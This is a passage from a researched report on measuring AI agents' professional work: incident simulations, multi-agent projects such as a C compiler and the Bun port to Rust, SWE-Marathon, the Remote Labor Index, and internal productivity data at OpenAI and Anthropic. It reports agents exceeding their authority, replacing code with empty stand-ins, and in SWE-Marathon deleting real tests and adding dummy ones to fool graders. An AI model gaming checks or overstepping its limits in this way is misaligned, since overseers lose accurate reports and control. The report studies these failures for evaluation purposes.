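### Working with and without a score

Agents do best on tasks that let them measure their progress. An agent that rewrites training code can time every version and keep the fastest, as in the score-guided searches described earlier. In the network simulation, a successful step usually gives the agent access it can test. Progress in fixing a failing service is harder to measure because an alarm may have stopped because the service recovered, traffic dropped or the damage moved elsewhere.

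Anthropic reports a similar contrast in research. In one experiment, agents had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so this test didn't compare them over equal time either. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

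For work without such a score, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unproductive next step and asked models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. If both figures applied to Mythos Preview, over two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be unproductive for the judging model to prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more than half the time.

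Agents can succeed without a visible score. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crash and confirmed a repair. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. But Anthropic chose the example, and a crash that an agent can reproduce at will gives it nearly as much information as a score. Many production faults are harder to reproduce because they appear only under a certain load or once a week.

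The tasks in these studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the score. An evaluator could isolate it by having the agent attempt the same service repairs twice, once with access to the graders' checks and once without. If most of the repairs that failed without the checks succeeded with them, better monitoring might help a firm more than a stronger model would.

### When nothing real can break

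Simulated services let evaluators test dangerous mistakes safely, but the usual pass-or-fail score gives the same result to an agent that does nothing for an hour and one that deletes the customer records. Tian and colleagues avoided this by measuring how much user traffic was affected by errors and delays. With Kimi K2.5, one system caused 50% more disruption than leaving the faults alone, and even Codex caused 32% more. With GPT-5.6 Luna, both systems reduced disruption.

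*Incident-Arena* ran each model 60 times at each reasoning setting, and rare disasters are hard to detect in so few runs. An agent that destroyed no data in 60 runs could still have a true rate of data loss as high as 5%. At that rate, an agent that handled a hundred incidents a year would destroy data about five times.

Agents may also exceed their authority when nobody has specified what they're allowed to do. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents with vague operating instructions did so in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs. An experienced engineer might ask a database's owner before changing it. Most benchmarks don't include an owner to ask, so they can't test whether an agent would ask before going ahead.

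People behave differently when nothing is at stake. An engineer in a simulation can skip the backup and the second opinion that she would insist on at work, so her measured time may be shorter than the task would take her there. An agent might also be more careful or less careful when it believes a system is real. Models can often recognise a test, so Fu and colleagues wrote their instructions to make this less likely.

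Records of real incidents include those consequences, but they make it harder to tell what the agent contributed. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that helps engineers investigate failures in large computer systems. In the groups that adopted it, assisted incidents took about 52% less time to bring under control. The comparison is observational, so the assisted incidents may have been easier or handled by better-staffed teams.

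## Testing whole projects that take people days or months

A professional can spend months on one program, but most of the tasks described so far take a person minutes or hours. An evaluator can't predict success on a long project by adding up results on short tasks, because the parts of a project affect one another. Suppose an agent building a booking system for a chain of clinics decides in its first hour to store appointment times without a time zone. It then builds the calendar, the reminders and the invoices on that decision. Each part passes its own tests, and the mistake appears only when the chain opens a clinic in another time zone and somebody has to change every part.

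Parts that work separately can also fail together, and the number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of parts. Five components form 10 pairs, while 20 form 190. Somebody also has to interpret the requirements. "Patients can cancel online" doesn't specify how late they can cancel or who gets the free slot. The instructions for a one-hour test can answer such questions, but a project of several months raises too many to list in advance, so engineers settle them as they go, often by asking.

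### A C compiler from 16 agents

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler in early 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had no internet access, and worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions. Carlini puts the cost of using the model at just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites he tried. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program.

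Carlini specified parts of the design and left the details to the agents. He put most of his effort into their working environment. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks to stop such changes.

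The agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Building Linux was a single task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got around this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. Even then, some files worked separately but failed in pairs.

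The finished compiler still depends on GCC for one step in starting Linux on PC processors. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were buggy. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

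Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and called it a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Carlini calls the code's quality reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. He also says that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. That comparison leaves out the time he spent on the tests and relies on his own estimate, not a measured human baseline.

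### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Michael Truell, the head of the code-editor company Cursor, announced that hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.2 had built a web browser in a week. Code Mastery Centre's *Cursor's Ambitious AI Project* (2026) quotes him as saying "It kind of works!" and that the code ran to more than three million lines. Cursor's own post, quoted in Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), reports over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens used. Token counts like this are hard to convert into dollars because providers usually charge less for text that the scaffold resends.

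According to *FastRender*, a set of notes named after the browser, nobody intervened during the week. People had decided beforehand how the agents would divide the work. Some planned it, others carried it out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Web browsers also have detailed public standards, so Cursor didn't have to work out from scratch what the program should do.

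Willison tried the browser, and Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces his description. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the name on the tab was garbled, the buttons had the wrong style, and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Programmers who read the code found that it used existing libraries for reading web pages and for part of their layout, so "from scratch" was an exaggeration.

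The project is good evidence that agents can keep adding to a program for a week, but much weaker evidence that they could replace a browser team, whose users expect websites to work. The line counts don't measure how well websites work, since a browser with twice as much code may display no more pages correctly.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. It often had memory errors, such as using memory it had already released. It was written in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to avoid these errors, while the compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of them. In May 2026 Bun's creator used agents to translate Bun into Rust (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

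The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows in Claude Code, many of them running an early version of Claude Fable 5. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth fixed them. As many as 64 agents worked at once. Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model, so its bill would be a poor guide to another firm's costs.

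The agents had an unusually complete specification, since the new program was supposed to behave exactly like the old one. They also had Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks and works on either version. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

The agents needed supervision, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. Within two minutes of starting the first full run, they were undoing one another's unsaved work. Later, when told to make all the code compile, they replaced some functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

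The first translation took about two days and none of the code ran, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* After untangling the dependencies between parts, Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May, the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

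Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner says that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it uses the Rust version. As of 19 July, other developers could get the port only as a preview, so outside users had had little chance to find its faults.

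It is also too early to tell whether the port achieved its purpose. The Zig version went through the same tests and still had the memory errors that Sumner wanted to remove, so passing the tests mainly shows that the new version behaves like the old one. Rust's compiler should prevent many of these errors, but the port contains some "unsafe" code, which is exempt from some of the compiler's checks. Sumner plans to reduce the amount of unsafe code gradually. Months of crash reports from ordinary users would be better evidence than the test suite.

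The port is stronger evidence that agents let a small team do the work of a larger one than that agents can work unsupervised. Sumner knows Bun better than anybody, so he is an extreme example of a high-context worker. He decided that the port was worth doing, chose to translate everything at once, and noticed when the agents were avoiding the work. Nothing in the project indicates that the agents could have done it without him. If his estimate is right, one expert with agents did in 11 days what would have taken a team a year.

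The compiler and the port also had existing programs to copy or check against, which somebody building the clinics' booking system would not have. Lattner writes in his review that AI is taking over rewriting and translation, and the Bun port supports this. The case is weaker for new products, where much of the work is finding out what the program should do.

### SWE-Marathon

Companies can choose which demonstrations to publish, so the published ones don't show how often agents fail at such projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold five attempts at each of 20 projects. One project is to rewrite Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. Others are to build working copies of Slack and Excel. Each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, though these times are estimated, not measured.

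No combination passed more than 30% of its 100 attempts. The strongest models tested were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better. Agents had 2 to 10 hours, depending on the project, but didn't know their deadline. An engineer who knew she had three hours might finish the most important features first.

Most projects require every test to pass. One project, like Carlini's, is to write a C compiler in Rust. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a compiler that had passed 778 of the 780 visible tests, and it scored zero. Carlini's compiler, which passed 99% of most suites, would probably have scored zero too. Either compiler might be useful to a firm with an engineer to finish it, but requiring every test to pass is appropriate for testing the claim that no engineer is needed.

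An agent also grades several of the projects by using the finished program through its graphical interface. One Slack clone passed all the tests of its servers and messaging but was unusable, because the registration window never closed and nobody could get past it to send a message.

Attempts that used more tokens did not succeed more often. Desai and colleagues ranked attempts by token use within each project, so that difficult projects wouldn't distort the comparison. The fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3% of the time. On a project to translate a robot-control model from one machine learning library to another, the typical successful attempt used 2.2 million tokens and the typical failed attempt used 9.0 million.

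This doesn't mean that a bigger budget makes agents worse, because agents that get stuck keep using tokens. In one attempt, an agent made the same tool request 877 times in a row. To measure the effect of the budget, an evaluator would have to assign different token limits at random and compare the results. SWE-Marathon does show that high token use is a poor sign of progress.

To find out why attempts failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failures on ten of the projects:

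| Main reason for failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent cheated | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent's own tests were inadequate | 4.0% |

Nearly a third of the failures happened because the agents ran out of time, so the results don't show what they could do in the two weeks that Carlini's agents had. One agent ran out of time after three hours on a tool for Java programmers, with 42.8% of the main tests passing. The table also relies on the judgment of a single model and leaves out all the product copies.

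Lack of time is a weaker excuse for cheating. In 10.2% of all attempts, the agent submitted work designed to fool the grader. For example, the Kubernetes project requires that at least 3,000 tests pass. After about 25 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that the honest work was infeasible, emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. The graders gave no credit for any of the 132 cheating submissions the researchers identified, but the researchers would have missed cheating that left no trace. The cheating rate was 26% of attempts for GPT-5.5, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for MiniMax M2.7.

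### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that professionals had already done, most of it for clients on the freelance marketplace Upwork, whereas SWE-Marathon's projects were written for a test. Its 240 projects come from areas such as product design, architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications, and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The average project took 29 hours, and half took less than 11.5.

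Each project consists of the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

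When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, the best rate was about 16%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
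| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 of the 218 projects that the evaluators could use before the US government restricted access to the model. The lower rate corresponds to 38 of 240, so it probably includes the missing projects. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 is roughly 12 to 21%.

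These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so agents can probably do better now. The description on Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page is even older and still gives scores in the low single digits.

### How much of the rise came from the models?

The newer models also had much more time and better tools. In the first evaluations, the index's own scaffolds gave models one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The three latest models had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results.

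The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects changes in both models and scaffolds. Better conditions are unlikely to explain all of it. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the index's developers had already extended the time limit and added software. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both ran in Claude Code with the critic. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, mostly because Fable 5's tokens cost more. Rerunning one of the 2025 models under the new conditions would show how much the conditions added.

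The rate also combines software with design, audio and video work, so an agent could do well on the software projects and still have a low overall rate. For example, if a quarter of the projects were software and an agent completed 40% of them, an overall rate of 15.8% would mean that it completed only about 8% of the others. The index also excludes back-end development, the part of software work that users don't see, because evaluators can't easily judge it on the index's web platform. This leaves out nearly all the work that some experienced software engineers do.

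How long these projects take people is a poor guide to how hard they are for agents. Agents did as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating a time horizon. It notes, for example, that agents can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but can finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. METR's finding that longer tasks are harder for agents may hold for software but not for remote work as a whole.

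The index also includes a case of a model judge that was too lenient with newer agents. The developers adjusted the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four older agents. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% accepted by people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was misshapen. To detect this, the judge would have had to open the model in design software, which is the kind of work agents are still worst at.

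### Projects with everything in the brief

Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index alongside two other benchmarks of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing, and APEX-Agents has tasks for bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The best scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. All three benchmarks are presented as representative of valuable professional work, but their scores differ so much that a score on any one of them is weak evidence about professional work in general.

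Brand and Burnham's main objection to all three benchmarks is that the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and delivers one result. It never has to ask what the client meant, show a draft or respond to a change of plan. It also works without the context of a particular business's policies, habits and strategy. Two of the benchmarks supply only the necessary information, while an employee has to find it among old files and unfinished projects. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files on purpose, but Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic they are.

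This is less of a problem for a claim about freelancers, who often work from a self-contained brief. But Mazeika and colleagues still removed some of the difficulty by excluding projects that required interaction with people. The freelancers also supplied the briefs after finishing the work, when they knew which information had mattered.

The objection limits only what a high score could prove. An agent that fails 84% of projects with complete instructions is not ready to replace the people who do those projects. If a later agent passed 90%, clients could reasonably stop hiring people for much of this work, but they would still lack evidence that the agent could do the job of an employee who works out what the instructions should contain.

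Brand and Burnham call for benchmarks with more complete tasks in the messy setting of real work. For the booking system, an evaluator could reveal that one clinic is in another time zone only if the agent asks where the clinics are. Halfway through, the client could decide that patients may book for their children. The evaluator would grade the system after that change and count how many questions the client had to answer.

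## Checking the result against professionals' daily work

Employees at AI companies now give much of their daily work to agents, and two of these companies have estimated how often the agents finish it alone. These estimates reflect real work more closely than any benchmark does, because nobody wrote the tasks to test an agent. But they are harder to interpret, because nobody defined success in advance or timed a person on the same tasks.

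### Unaided success at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build computing systems, so the tasks include software and systems engineering.

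The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how the company produced an earlier set of figures. An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the success rates cover only tasks with a fairly clear result. The successes in that edition also include tasks where a person stepped in to help the agent, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from about February to July.

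EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two editions' figures don't form a single series. The November rates count only unaided successes.

These rates vary widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's estimates with others reported by TechRadar and by a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories that may overlap with narrower ones.

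| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst on the work most like a software engineer's job. Task length may explain part of the difference, because a person can often answer a technical question in minutes, while a change to the systems that run a model may take days. Even so, a firm that wants to replace engineers should give more weight to the 25% and 29% than to the 79%.

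### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Naam compares both companies' figures with what benchmarks would predict. He calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then converts scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into METR's 80% time horizons, and gets predictions of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. These are 41 and 33 times longer than the companies' figures. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too high.

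Naam blames the benchmarks' reliance on tasks that a program can score, which leaves out messier office work. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range, we can put METR's logistic curve through the two success rates:

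| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, but this calculation makes no such adjustment. It also extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those the curve is based on. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be about 10 minutes.

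The calculation supports Naam's claim of slow growth at 80% success, but not at 50%. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update. But the implied horizon is short at both success rates. METR had already estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, over five times what OpenAI's October rates imply.

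### Are the benchmarks really that far off?

Some of the gap may arise because METR times contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If Naam's 16 minutes are an employee's time, a contractor might need between 80 minutes and almost five hours for the same task, which would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold.

Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and points out that his gaps are larger. But dividing 33 by ten leaves a gap of about 3.3, which is less than two doublings, or six or seven months of progress at METR's rate. We don't know whether the correction applies, because OpenAI describes its times only as estimates for "a human". If the estimates are already for a newcomer, the whole gap remains. OpenAI could check by timing an employee and a contractor on a sample of the tasks.

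Ambiguous requests can also make an 80% horizon very short. If 15% of requests are impossible to complete as written, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, an agent completes 94% of tasks only when they are about an eighth as long as those it completes 80% of the time. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length.

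This might help explain why the 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon grew, since a limit on the success rate affects the 80% horizon much more. Naam says that adjusting for impossible requests doesn't change his overall conclusions, but the adjustment has to be accurate, because a small error in the share of these requests has a large effect on the 80% horizon.

Neither company's success rate has a human baseline. A person given the same requests would also fail some of them, or would ask what the sender meant. If an agent asks a sensible question and the researcher answers it, a strict count of unaided successes may treat that as a failure. The 46% success rate would be close to human performance if colleagues could complete only 60% of the same requests without a further message, but far below it if they could complete 95%.

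Researchers also change what they delegate as models improve, which could distort the trend in either direction. OpenAI's September edition reports that they were delegating more high-level and long tasks. If tasks of the same length also became harder, the success rate would understate how much the models improved. But the same edition reports notable growth in technical help and monitoring, where agents do best. If an agent completes 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of its work with coding making up the rest, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agent.

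The figures don't include the tasks researchers keep for themselves. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. An agent could therefore complete every task it was given and still do only part of each researcher's job.

I think Naam's figures are a good reason not to expect an agent with an eight-hour benchmark horizon to take over a day of an employee's work today. They are weaker evidence that progress is slow, because the delegated tasks changed and a limit on the success rate could hide much of the improvement.

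### Timing developers with and without AI

Success rates for unaided agents don't cover the most common arrangement, in which a professional works with an agent. Controlled trials measure how this affects the professional's speed. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The trial covered tools from February to June 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. It is still useful for showing that developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed, since these developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

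METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reports a "speedup of -18%" for the developers who had also taken part in the first trial, which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The numbers are changes in working time, so a minus sign means that the tasks took less time with AI:

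| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial are speedups, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers stayed out because they refused to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

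This effect can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 3.8 hours and the other three to one hour, saving 26% of her time across all ten. If she keeps the three tasks that benefit most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those that benefited most, the overall speedup would be about 20%.

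TFD deliberately chose assumptions that produce a large speedup, and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher, because the calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble ones in the data. Some of them may have sped up far more, such as a task that falls from 20 hours to 2 and so takes 90% less time. We can't determine from the trial how many such tasks there were.

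Other problems affect the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If the unfinished tasks were unusually slow, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to count their hours. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had AI.

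METR is considering several new designs. It could give every developer the same fixed tasks, so no one could hold tasks back, but developers would no longer be doing their own work. It could instead assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might agree to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules.

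### From faster coding to finished products

Even an accurate measure of coding speed wouldn't show how much more a firm produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote by more than they increased the number of software releases. We should expect this if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes ten days, four spent writing code and six spent on planning, review and testing. If AI halves the coding time, the release takes eight days, and the team can produce 25% more releases. If coding took no time, the team could produce only 67% more.

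OpenAI's data have a similar problem. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had more computing power by then. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main limits on progress.

OpenAI's models have improved only slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the field. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months without a similar jump in the rate of progress.

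### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR found a much larger acceleration at Anthropic. Its researchers examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions the following week. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings and describes what METR had access to, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

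METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two conclusions don't completely conflict, since spending pays for staff, data and experiments as well as compute, but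 AI's share remains in dispute.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration. It measures tasks that are easy to verify, and METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. But METR's data include unreleased models that outsiders can't test, so public benchmark results might miss some of the acceleration.

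Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on the missing evidence. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute.

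The staff told METR that AI speeds up research "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions", though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the finding in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. The best evidence for a large speedup at an AI company is therefore mainly about people working with agents.

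### Why a faster professional is not a replaced one

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if staff did 55% of their work 12 times as fast, the total time would only fall by about half.

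A productivity trial like METR's has a developer in both conditions, so it can't measure how an agent performs without one. Testing replacement would require a third condition, in which an agent gets the original request and works without help. Maintainers would then review the results from all three conditions without knowing which condition each came from. An agent could make developers much faster and still fail most of the tasks it attempted alone.

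A speedup can still reduce the number of jobs. If every task took 18% less time, a firm that wanted the same amount of software as before would need only 82 developers instead of 100.

OpenAI's staff seem to value agents more than some human help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model combined. This is the strongest evidence here that an agent can replace an experienced assistant. But the respondents work for the company that makes the model, and they were comparing two kinds of help for themselves, not judging whether the model could do their own jobs.

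In another survey, OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If they meant it, they value a team of six with these agents as much as a team of ten without, which implies that the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This effect is large but far smaller than the 12-fold estimate at Anthropic. The 1.7 figure may also overstate the agents' long-term value, because suddenly losing them would badly disrupt a team that has reorganised its work around them.

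In the same report, researchers described where the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models came from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

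Researchers also complained that agents lack judgment about which research is worth doing, and that the agents' work needs close review. TechRadar notes that seemingly finished tasks can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct, and often an experienced person is the one who notices them.

At OpenAI, agents have taken over at least one job that people used to do for each other. Several teams held regular sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took more of their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Its members now use the time to improve OpenAI's systems.

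## Setting budgets and counting the cost of failure

At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. An engineer paid $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, and most firms use agents far less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at a mid-sized software company used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code in all of April 2026. Whether an agent is worth using depends on how much it costs to run, how often it succeeds and how much its failures cost.

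### Success against spending

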